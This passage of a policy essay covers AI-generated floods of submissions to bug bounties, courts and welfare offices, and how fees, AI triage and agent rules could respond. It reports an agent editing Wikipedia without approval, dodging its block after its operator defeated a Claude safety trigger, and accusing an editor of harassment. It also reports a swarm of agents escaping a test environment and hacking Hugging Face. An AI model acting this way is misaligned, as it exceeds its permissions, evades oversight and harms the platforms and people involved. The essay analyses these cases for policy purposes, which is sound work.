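Yet bounty hunters as a group are finding more that is worth paying for. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that payouts in the first half of 2026 were 26 percent higher than a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). A cap or closure aimed at junk therefore also turns away some of those findings. Apple's cap, for example, applies equally to a skilled researcher with ten proven flaws and to someone with ten guesses.

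A deposit would have had this problem too. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the maintainers confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. If each finding had required a $50 deposit, refundable only for a confirmed vulnerability, the sender would have lost $2,000, mostly for pointing out real bugs. curl had asked for the scan, but Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider if the findings stayed so trivial. A limit on the number of submissions would have counted the whole email as one.

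### Letting AI do the checking

The main objection to this is that cheap inference also makes checking cheaper. If a model can find a flaw for 9 cents, another model might be able to assess it for a few dollars, and that price should fall too. Reviewers even have some advantages, since they know the product and can reuse one test environment for every report.

The software company Elastic has built such a system for its bounty programme. A model analyses each report. If it recommends a test, the system starts a fresh virtual machine, installs Elastic's software, follows the reporter's steps in an isolated container and interprets what happens. The machine always shuts down after 30 minutes, so a malicious report cannot occupy it for longer. The system attaches its assessment to the report and passes both to a person.

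Elastic built the system partly to test its own workflow product, so it has an interest in good results. Because reports still go to a person afterwards, the system can shorten human review but not eliminate it.

HackerOne goes further and lets its agents close clear spam, duplicates and reports that don't apply. It introduced this gradually, after the agents had proved more accurate than its existing baseline. Such filtering saves the most time when most reports are bad. Suppose 100 reports arrive, each needs four hours, and a filter removes 90 percent of the junk but also 5 percent of the valid reports:

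| | Mostly junk | Mostly valid |
|---|---|---|
| Junk and valid reports | 95 and 5 | 10 and 90 |
| Human review without the filter | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| Human review with the filter | 57 hours | 346 hours |
| Valid reports removed by mistake | 0.25 | 4.5 |

curl in 2025 was closer to the first column, and curl in late 2026 is closer to the second. With mostly valid reports, the filter saves little time and discards more good work. AI would then have to help with the assessment and the repair themselves. It already does some of this, since several of the 45 findings came with patches that were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer still had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

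A lack of specialised knowledge also limits review. Splunk, which sells software for analysing machine data, found that a general model needs detailed information about the product before its verdicts are useful, and that careful verification still takes real work.

In Naito's model, AI that makes reviewers faster raises capacity but not its growth rate, so it only postpones the overload, though possibly by years. If AI took over 95 percent of the work, the office with 30 percent growth would gain the 11.4 years calculated earlier. At curl's recent pace, with reports doubling in a year, it would gain a little over four. Models that improved every year could keep extending the delay, as long as the share of work left to humans also kept shrinking.

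Software may also run short of bugs to report, since each fix removes one. Stenberg expects the wave to slow eventually, although he thinks curl's options allow an almost infinite number of odd combinations to test. There is no comparable limit on the number of submissions patent offices and journals could receive.

### What a machine can settle

The problem is easiest to solve in mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules. It rejects a false proof however persuasive it sounds, and it can check thousands without a mathematician reading any of them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its author says it means, which usually takes much less time than reading the proof, and decide whether the result is interesting. For correctness alone, L is close to zero, and hardly any friction is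 needed even when there are many submissions. Naito's analysis excludes such fields for this reason.

Security reports can partly be checked automatically. A reproducer either crashes the program or it doesn't, so a project that requires one can reject invented flaws without human review. GitHub asks researchers to verify and reproduce their findings and include a working demonstration. Since a model can now write a reproducer in minutes, this requirement takes an honest reporter little effort, and it still stops people who report flaws that don't exist. It therefore burdens dishonest users more, relative to honest ones, than most frictions do.

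But a crash does not show that anyone is in danger. Anthropic's findings for curl came with reproducers, and 41 of the 45 pointed to real problems, yet the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities. The rest would hardly ever arise or would not hurt anyone. Somebody who knows how people use the software has to make that judgement. Sprague gives the example of a refund process that customers can abuse without causing a crash, because every step in it may work exactly as the programmers intended.

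Automated tests can check even less of the work in patent examination, court cases and most peer review. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, which would catch many invented references, but it has no fixed procedure for establishing whether the case supports the argument.

### Who answers for the verdict

Naito argues that AI checking doesn't remove the need for a responsible person. A model that judges submissions can be wrong, so someone must check its judgements, and the same is true of any second model used to check the first. Where the law or an employer holds a person accountable, that person must do the final check, and their time is limited. An examiner who approves whatever the model recommends is certifying something that no person has reviewed.

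The argument is strongest if the person must answer for every decision. An organisation that answers for its overall error rate can check a sample instead, and the sample doesn't have to grow with V. If people review 400 of the model's decisions and find errors in 5 percent, the true rate is probably between 3 and 7 percent, whether the model made 4,000 decisions or 400,000. HackerOne's comparison with its baseline follows similar reasoning. If an agent closes a valid finding, the reporter may be able to submit it again or publish it.

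Sampling works less well against people who adapt. A submitter with a cheap agent can try a thousand variations until one gets past the model, and last month's error rate is a poor guide to how the model will handle them. Random samples also rarely include the one decision in ten thousand that would be disastrous.

Naito also points out that people can be harmed more often even as a checker improves. Suppose AI triples the number of applications to a drug regulator, and better screening halves the share of harmful ones that get through. The regulator would approve 50% more harmful drugs than before, despite its lower error rate.

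## What happened when public services were flooded, and who pays for the friction

Naito's drug regulator is hypothetical, but many public offices already report surges that they blame on AI. Schmitz and colleagues searched for such surges in twelve countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Japan and the United States. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI agents cause and that substantially strains the service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

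### How the 84 cases came together

For each country, a language model suggested services in the same 13 areas, such as benefits, tax, courts and public consultations. This produced 2,288 candidates. Models then researched nearly all of them, and a person reviewed each decision to keep or drop one. The whole search used about $200 worth of model tokens. A case had to meet three criteria:

1. There is a plausible and specific way for AI to make the service easier to use, such as drafting a complaint that people can then submit online.
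2. Official statements or another good source show a change in demand that fits this explanation. Rising numbers alone did not count.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source attributes the change to AI.

Fewer than one in twenty candidate cases met all three criteria, mostly because nobody had publicly blamed AI. The 84 cases that met them come from 11 jurisdictions, and the largest group, with 19 cases, concerns courts and other legal services.

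| What the cases have in common | Share of the 84 cases |
|---|---|
| Submissions became longer or more complex | 90% |
| AI-generated text is the main mechanism | 87% |
| Officials themselves say AI is involved | 69% |
| The number of submissions rose | 60% |
| Submissions became both more numerous and more complex | 50% |

In almost all of these cases, people had a model write the text and did everything else by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Such agents would be harder to notice, because officials can often recognise a machine-written letter, but a form with short fields looks the same whether a person or an agent fills it in.

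The study's design can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. The search was limited to positive cases, and just 25 of them have yearly figures, some of which start rising before the release of ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many independent sources are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But officials read the same news and may find it easier to blame AI than to admit to a staff shortage, so the individual cases need other evidence.

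### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over matters such as benefits, wheelchairs and parental allowances. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) explains that access is deliberately easy. Claimants rarely pay anything for proceedings and don't need a lawyer. The remaining barrier was having to write a convincing claim.

A survey by a German judges' journal, cited by the newspaper, found that ordinary suits rose by 10 percent in 2025 and urgent applications by 47 percent. An urgent application is a request for a quick provisional ruling, for example to restore a benefit before the rent is due. Judges deal with these first, so other cases wait. Many applications now run to 20 pages or more, and Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) mentions filings of up to 300 pages in Saxony. *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026) reports that the president of the Federal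 Social Court warned in August that the surge in urgent applications could block the justice system.

Other figures are less alarming. The court president quoted in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) attributes the jump in urgent cases largely to AI, but the backlog grew by only 4.4 percent, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) reports almost 20 percent more cases in Hesse in 2025, after years of decline. North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts received 66,308 suits, 9.3 percent more than in 2024 but 26 percent fewer than in 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). These courts have handled more suits before, though perhaps with more judges and shorter files.

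The rise accelerated in 2026. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, cites figures from two advocacy groups and a lawyers' association. From January to July, urgent court applications against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support, rose by 125 percent from a year earlier. Lawsuits rose by 19 percent, and objections filed with the jobcentres rose by 31 percent.

The advocacy groups blame harsher decisions rather than AI. Germany has also replaced its basic benefit with a stricter one, and taz described its effects on families in November. Both explanations may be right, since harsher decisions give more people a reason to object and a chatbot makes objecting easy.

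### A $405 fee that stayed the same

US federal courts have a designed barrier, a $405 fee to file a civil suit, which is about twice the typical fee in a state court. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) has data on more than 4.5 million federal cases. People represented themselves in about 11 percent of cases between 2005 and 2022, and in 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers stayed roughly constant. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) lists another 29,323 self-represented suits for 2026 as of May.

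The increase was large in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, but there was almost none in patent and securities cases, which need experts and long proceedings. The fee is the same in all of them, so the difference fits the idea that the effort of writing had kept people from filing.

A fixed fee cannot make up for the loss of that effort. Suppose a complaint takes 60 hours to write by hand, and the writer's time is worth $20 an hour. With the fee, suing costs $1,605. If a model cuts the work to five hours, suing costs $505, and people with an expected gain between these two amounts now have a reason to sue. To restore the old threshold, the court would have to charge $1,505. (Courts can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it, so it was never a barrier for everyone.)

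Shah and Levy also measured how much work these cases create. A self-represented case now produces 23.3 docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court rose by 158 percent.

An AI detector flagged 1 percent of sampled complaints in 2023 and 18 percent in early 2026. Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to it at once, leaving no comparison group.

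Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings began to rise in 2021, that household debt was growing, and that AI detectors are unreliable. It notes that the self-represented share also rose from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012. Debt doesn't explain the recent rise very well, though, because people who fall behind on payments are usually defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of plaintiffs nearly doubled.

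Georgetown Law also suggests that more people brought their own cases because federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025, which fits the increase among plaintiffs better. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of 2.8 million filings, found a similar increase in the share of plaintiffs representing themselves, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent, which persisted after adjusting for earlier trends and other factors. Such adjustments cannot fully separate the effect of AI from that of a political change in the same period.

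### Which services are most exposed

The two court systems share risk factors from a list of 13 by Schmitz and colleagues. Five of the 13 affect how likely flooding is: how capable agents are, how many people can use them, how easily agents can use the service's interface, how much effort a submission used to take, and how much a successful one is worth. The other eight affect how much damage flooding does. They include how efficiently the office works, whether the law obliges it to process every submission, and whether its budget assumes that many eligible people won't apply.

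Courts do badly on most of these factors. They accept long texts, a win can be worth a lot, and judges must deal with every case. Public consultations also attract machine-written comments, but authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed responses in batches. Schmitz and colleagues expect tax returns to be at risk too, because people who don't have to file often skip a complicated return if they expect only a small refund. Each person can file only one return a year, which limits the number. Nobody has yet tested how well the 13 factors predict flooding.

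### What governments did about it

Governments responded explicitly in 56 percent of the cases, often with no more than guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues counted three more substantial kinds of response:

| Response | Share of the 84 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for staff | 25% | Brazil improved its detection of fake medical certificates |
| Added friction | 17% | Japan blocked some network addresses from a public consultation |
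| Small redesigns | 15% | South Korea introduced a service that checks whether case numbers are real |

Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. A fee is quick to introduce where a payment system exists, whereas redesigning a service can take years. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect governments to resort to friction in an emergency, and think it will usually be enough to keep services running. They base these expectations on earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns, and did not measure how well the recent responses worked.

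Their own figures give some reason for doubt. In 34 of the 84 cases, submissions became more complex but not more numerous, so limiting the number per person would do little. In another 42 cases, such a limit would address only part of the problem. A form with fixed fields would restrict length directly, but it would require a redesign, and courts may not be able to refuse what doesn't fit.

A high enough fee will always reduce the number of submissions, but the American example suggests that it might have to be very high. The law also often forbids charging people who apply for welfare.

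The Netherlands took a narrower approach to companies that file objections to property tax valuations on behalf of homeowners. A reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of requests. A company that files in bulk therefore earns less from each success, while a homeowner who objects to a wrong valuation loses only the company's help.

### Who stays away

According to taz, the justice ministers of Germany's states called in November 2026 for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the idea as a personal contribution for AI-written applications.

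To use round figures for illustration, a €50 fee would take 9 percent of a month's income from someone living on €550 and less than 1 percent from someone with €5,500. Most people who file urgent applications against a jobcentre are in the first position, and many are asking the court for the money they would need to pay the fee. If the fee applied only to AI-written applications, the court would also have to decide who used AI. Georgetown Law's response cites research in which AI detectors wrongly flagged the writing of non-native speakers more often than other people's, so immigrants who wrote their own applications might be charged.

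Schmitz and colleagues point to evidence that friction in general deters poorer people, those with weaker digital skills and other vulnerable people more than everyone else. In the Indonesian experiment described at the beginning, however, requiring a trip to an office improved targeting. That trip was a mild burden, and richer households had less reason to make it. An in-person requirement is much harder on someone who uses a wheelchair, cares for a child or lives far from the office. Closing online channels would also take away the help that agents now give these people. The most capable agents also cost money, so wealthier applicants may cope more easily with whatever friction remains.

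Many of the additional submissions are probably justified. According to Sell, a quarter to a third of the objections against jobcentres that were settled in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, and officials' mistakes or omissions accounted for 51 percent of the successful ones. People file about half a million objections a year. If the 31 percent increase continued for a year and the additional objections succeeded at the same rate, they would lead to at least partial corrections of another 39,000 to 52,000 decisions. A measure that prevented the additional objections would leave those decisions uncorrected.

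The additional claims could also be weaker than the old ones. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2 percent of the suits that courts decided in 2025, down from 23.4 percent in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The rate would fall by about this much if suits rose by 10 percent and every additional one failed. But it was already falling before the surge, from 26.3 percent in 2022, and many suits decided in 2025 must have begun earlier.

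The American evidence is also mixed. Levy told MLex (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*) that self-represented people still very rarely win. Georgetown Law interprets the same data more favourably, saying these litigants now lose 6 percent less often and settle 3 percent more often.

AI agents can strain public budgets even when every claim is legitimate. The British welfare ministry bases its budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past, so if agents help all the others to claim too, spending will exceed the budget. The effort of applying saves the government money at the expense of eligible people who give up. Schmitz and colleagues expect some governments to respond by reducing benefits, which would also affect people who had always claimed.

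Doing nothing also burdens the courts, because judges have to examine AI-written arguments carefully even when parts of them are invented, and other claimants may wait longer as a result. The judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung (2026) proposes online filing assistance that anyone can use. This could produce shorter and more relevant applications without turning anyone away, but someone has to pay for the assistance.

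For family courts, the same association wants people to pay in advance for applications that merely repeat earlier ones the court has already handled properly (Reeßing, 2026, *Den Rechtsstaat nicht nur KI-fähig, sondern auch KI-fest machen!*). The rule would not affect someone with a single request. But an agent can easily reword an old application, so judges would still have to compare the two.

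Opponents in court also pay part of the cost. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports a law firm's finding that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49 percent in 2025. An employer normally has to pay a lawyer to answer each suit, including those that fail.

### What a carefully written application used to tell employers

Effort also gave reviewers information, which is the ordeal argument introduced earlier. The best measurements of what happens when this information disappears come from hiring. Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for small projects with a short proposal and a price (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025). Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin as saying that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes.

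Skilled workers find it easier to tailor a proposal to the job, so tailoring used to be worth the effort mainly for them. Once a tool does the writing, anyone can send a tailored proposal.

Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how well each proposal matched the job, and click records to measure how long workers spent on the proposal. Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, a considerable advantage when prices ranged from $30 to $250. More tailored proposals took more effort, and the workers who wrote them were more likely to complete the job successfully.

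After language models spread, employers placed much less value on tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less effort were more tailored.

To estimate the effect on who gets work, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the older data and simulated it without any written signals:

| | Change when proposals carry no information |
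|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% |
| Total benefit to workers | −4% |
| Total benefit to employers | Up by less than 1% |

Able workers lose because they tend to charge more and can no longer show that they are worth it. Employers hire weaker workers but pay less, so they are about as well off as before. The workers' overall loss is fairly small because they save the time they used to spend writing.

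The simulation assumes that written proposals become worthless and that employers find no other way to recognise ability. The second assumption is probably too strict. In the experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, candidates' use of AI raised evaluators' errors in judging expertise by 4 to 9 percent. Evaluators responded by asking for 6 to 9 percent more information of other kinds, such as background checks, which cost more than reading a text. A study of cover letters, *Labor market signals* (2026), found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that mattered little, so the improvement did not lead to more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants might have used AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

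An employer can also ignore most of the 60 applications and interview five people. A court or benefits office has to consider every applicant, and never had the right to reward good writing. It can ask for evidence that takes more effort to obtain, such as a doctor's certificate, but that effort falls on the applicant. In Brazil, some people have applied for disability benefits with certificates generated by AI.

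## Rules for agents: where to place the cost and whom to hold responsible

Fees, limits and identity checks usually apply at the court or website that receives a request, because it has to handle the flood of requests. But before an agent's refund claim arrives, somebody has set the agent up, one company runs it, another supplies the model, and a bank or phone company provides the account. Lawmakers could impose these measures on any of them.

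### Who sees the abuse and who can pay

| Where the cost falls | What can be observed there | Who pays | How abusers avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving site | Each submission and sometimes whether it was false, but rarely who sent it | Everyone who submits, unless the site can tell abusers apart | New accounts, rented addresses, posing as a person |
| Payment or identity provider | One card or phone number in use at many sites, but not what the submissions say | The account holder | Stolen cards, rented identities |
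| Company running the agent | The agent's instructions and actions at every site | The company, which can pass the cost on to customers | Running the agent on one's own computer |
| Model provider | Text going into and out of the model, but often not what happens to it next | The provider, through its prices | Switching provider or downloading a model |
| Person who deployed the agent | What the agent is for | That person, up to what they own | Anonymity or a false name |

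Suppose the refund schemer sends 10,000 false claims, ten to each of 1,000 shops. Each shop sees only ten plausible letters, and since one claim in a hundred succeeds, about nine shops in ten never pay out. The company running the agent sees all 10,000, but it can't tell from the number alone that the claims are false, because a company that helps honest customers complain might also send thousands. Only the shops can find out which claims are false. To stop the scheme early, they would have to report those claims to the company running the agent, so they would need to know which company that is.

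Two rows of the table don't apply when a scammer runs a downloadable model and the agent on a home computer, because no company is watching. Model providers' limits still restrain people who need the strongest models, but a false refund claim doesn't require one.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

American courts have begun to decide which of these parties is legally responsible. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there on request. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the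 assistant, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'.

An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August, for reasons explained in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. They limited the ruling to this law and these facts, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong. On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

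The ruling shifts responsibility from the company towards the user. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times among the platforms whose terms restrict automated access. The head of product at the social network X has threatened to ban any user who experiments with such access. Such terms are weaker against people who never log in. In a 2024 case between Meta and the data company Bright Data, a court allowed logged-out visitors to scrape public pages.

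Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's analysis, warns that if sites enforce such terms aggressively, people could incur serious liability for failing to check whether each site allows their agent. But he also notes that Amazon had made its refusal clear, and that site owners need some legal power to keep attackers out.

### The argument against shutting agents out

Pattison and colleagues want new rules instead of more lawsuits under old ones. They argue that a website should not exclude an agent merely because it is an agent, and propose three principles. (One of the six, Matthew Boulos, works at the AI company Imbue.)

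1. Delegation: people who are entitled to use a service may normally use it through an agent they have authorised.
2. Transparency: agents identify themselves and whoever authorised them, and platforms disclose how they treat agents.
3. Proportional restriction: platforms restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and use the mildest measure that works.

The case for delegation starts from the fact that people already act through others. When a patient cannot decide, a relative may decide for them, and ignoring the relative means ignoring the patient's authority. A platform has a reason to stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, who might otherwise have paid for their own. But an agent would never have become a customer, so the platform loses no sale when a customer lets one use an account. Pattison and colleagues therefore compare an agent to a browser, which visitors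 can choose for themselves.

That comparison works less well for volume. A person can browse for only so many hours a day, but platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If a tenth of a site's visitors switched to such agents, its total traffic would almost triple. For now, users' agents account for a small part of the load. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate from Cloudflare's network that scrapers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025.

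The third principle is meant to deal with this. Pattison and colleagues borrow a legal test that a restriction passes only if it serves its stated aim, no milder measure would achieve that aim, and its harms do not outweigh its benefits. If the site in the example limited each agent to twice a person's traffic, its total load would rise by only 10 percent. If its servers can handle that, a complete ban fails the test.

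A platform can legitimately restrict agents to limit server costs, prevent fraud, or protect safety and other people's privacy, but not to shield its own agent from competitors or make it hard for customers to take their data elsewhere. Pattison and colleagues suggest that protecting advertising revenue may not be a legitimate reason either, because people may already use ad blockers. That argument is harder to make for a small publisher that pays its writers from advertising. Pattison and colleagues hope licensing deals and automatic payments will replace the lost income, and would allow restrictions based on costs in the meantime.

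They also discuss the objection that agents will overwhelm platforms built for people. They concede that while one agent editing Wikipedia may cause little trouble, hundreds could quickly swamp the volunteers who review pages. They answer that platforms may block agents where the harm is clear. A platform would not have to wait for the harm to occur, since credible findings from safety tests also count as evidence. Some places, such as support groups, could stay reserved for humans, but only as exceptions with a concrete justification.

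### Wikipedia's case for refusing

Wikipedia puts the burden on the other side. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, automated editors must be harmless and useful, have approval and use separate accounts. In March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began editing without approval and created several articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes what happened next:

- Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. The account confirmed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude.
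- An editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent went silent. Another editor blocked the account.
- Within a week, the agent was writing on its own talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit. The string no longer worked, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code.
- The agent posted a complaint accusing an editor of harassment, and lost access to the talk page too.

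The string let Wikipedia's editors use a control that the model provider had built in, until the operator got around it. It probably would have had no effect on an agent running a different model.

The agent later published a blog post calling the block fair. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* reports that, by the agent's account, someone had told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles itself and made changes without human approval. The agent also gave a name for its operator, but editors had no reliable way to check whether the name was correct. An agent could just as easily name a stranger, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing users' identities. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which used residential proxies and ignored warnings.

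That month, Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-written text. The previous guideline banned only using AI to write new articles from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* from Duke Reporters' Lab. The new one lets editors use models to refine their own writing, as long as they review the result and the model adds no content of its own. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, pointed out that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

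A limit on each agent's activity might not protect the volunteer reviewers. If 500 agents each edited as often as one keen person, they would all stay within a limit designed for people, and reviewers would have 500 more contributors to check. To apply a stricter limit to agents, reviewers would first have to identify which accounts were agents. A general ban has the same problem, but once reviewers recognise an agent, they don't have to judge its merits.

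Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales objects to AI editing mainly because of its quality. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he said that AI could not be trusted to edit directly but might usefully alert editors to news they would otherwise miss. People would still make the decisions, but someone would have to read the alerts.

Amazon claims the right to refuse agents because it owns its site. It argued in a petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, that the August ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for agents entering their systems. American competition law gives owners some support, since companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues reply that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use somebody else's site.

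Owning a site seems a weaker reason to restrict agents than protecting the time of unpaid reviewers, especially when the owner is a company that may want customers to use its own shopping assistant. Pattison and colleagues regard Wikipedia's response as compatible with their principles. The remaining disagreement is over whether sites must justify their restrictions or agents must justify their access. A large shop can pay staff to measure traffic and try milder restrictions, but a volunteer project would have to use its reviewers' time for that work, and may reasonably prefer to refuse agents first and approve useful ones one at a time.

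### Registering the owner

In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face announced that a swarm of agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. About 700 of them had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hugging Face learned whom to hold responsible because OpenAI came forward. If someone had run those agents anonymously with a downloaded model, the company might never have found out who was responsible.

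Registration would give agents a traceable owner from the start. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day of OpenAI's report, and the bill went to a Senate committee. It would give people a right to use agents on large platforms and require the companies providing those agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

Warner's June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. A platform could turn away an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the user had withdrawn permission. The platform could also set reasonable request thresholds and charge a fee above them. The fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and an agent provider could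 ask the FTC to review it. This is close to the proportional restriction that Pattison and colleagues propose.

A proportional fee could cover a platform's losses without deterring abuse. Suppose one in ten refund claims from agents is false, and one false claim in a hundred wins $50. The platform would lose an average of 5 cents per claim. If every agent paid 5 cents per claim, the schemer's average profit per false claim would fall only from 48 cents to 43. If the fee could instead be based on each provider's record, a provider whose agents sent only false claims would pay 50 cents per claim, and the schemer would lose money. The schemer would then try to register under a new name. The draft would allow the FTC to accept registrations on the provider's own word and evaluate them within 180 days, so a new name might cost very little.

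### Bonds, insurance and liability for volume

Registration identifies an owner but does not ensure that the owner can pay. As Davis Wright Tremaine note, the bill also does not settle who bears the loss when an authorised agent does something its user never approved. For example, an agent asked to book a good hotel in New York might choose one far more expensive than the user expected. A law could require providers to post a bond or buy insurance to cover such losses, just as many countries require drivers to insure their cars.

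A bond set by law would work like the stakes described earlier, except that it would cover damage at every site. Suppose each provider had to post $100,000. A company with 100,000 users would tie up $1 per user, which costs 10 cents a year at 10 percent interest. But Warner's draft also counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, and each of them would have to post the full $100,000. A bond of $1 per user would solve this, but then an abuser could register for $1 too.

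Insurance replaces the bond with a yearly premium. If the company's agents cause $20,000 of damage a year, an insurer has to charge 20 cents per user, plus its expenses. Victims would get their money even if the company went bankrupt. But the company would no longer bear most of the loss directly, so insurance discourages carelessness only if the premium rises with the damage. An insurer with no record of past claims would have to charge careful and careless providers about the same.

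Both measures work better for accidents than for deliberate fraud, because a fraudster who runs a downloaded model can skip registration. Sites would then have to detect the unregistered agent, as they do now.

The law could also make owners liable for the volume of requests their agents send, even if each request is harmless. American courts already do this to some extent under an old rule against interfering with other people's property. Pattison and colleagues describe two cases. In 2000 a court stopped a company whose crawler generated about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against Hamidi, who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers.

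The Intel ruling shows that this rule is poorly suited to floods that strain human reviewers. A thousand long complaints put little load on a server but can occupy an office for weeks. A law written for agents would need to count reviewers' time as harm and protect people who have good reasons to complain often.

Even then, it would only reach volume from one source. If 10,000 people's agents together produced 1.5 percent of a site's traffic, each person would account for 0.00015 percent, and nobody would sue over that. The company behind the agents would be the obvious party to sue. The August ruling treats the user as the one who accesses a site, but the judges did not extend that reasoning to civil wrongs, so a claim against the company may still be possible.

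### What honest agents run into

Measures against abusive agents also affect people who use agents for ordinary reasons. In *Block the abuse, not the future*, Joost describes setting up an official connection for AI agents on one website the same week a hosting company added a CAPTCHA to another of Joost's sites to keep agents out. The CAPTCHA also stopped human customers. Joost objects that it cannot distinguish a program scraping a customer database from an assistant fetching a page for a paying user.

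A busy person whose agent is blocked can do the task by hand, but someone who cannot easily read a screen or use a mouse may have no practical alternative. Sites could exempt disabled people, but they would then have to ask for proof of disability, and applying would be a new burden. A rule that admits everyone's authorised agent within reasonable limits avoids both problems.

Blocking all agents also gives honest ones a reason to hide. Suppose a task is worth $1 to a user, and a site detects 60 percent of disguised agents. If the site blocks every agent that identifies itself, an honest agent earns nothing, while a disguised one earns an average of 40 cents. If the site instead charges identified agents 5 cents, an honest agent earns 95 cents, more than it would in disguise.

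The refund schemer would still hide, because a disguised claim that gets through 40 percent of the time earns 18 cents on average, after the 2 cents spent on writing it. But an official entrance helps against the schemer because it leaves fewer honest agents in the traffic outside, so the site can treat that traffic more strictly.

Whoever controls access to a service gains power over everyone who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* warns that agents could let platforms control what people do online, much as recommendation algorithms let them control what people see. It adds that independent agents could weaken that control by finding better deals and avoiding manipulative designs. A platform that admits only its own agent would gain that control without facing competition from independent agents.

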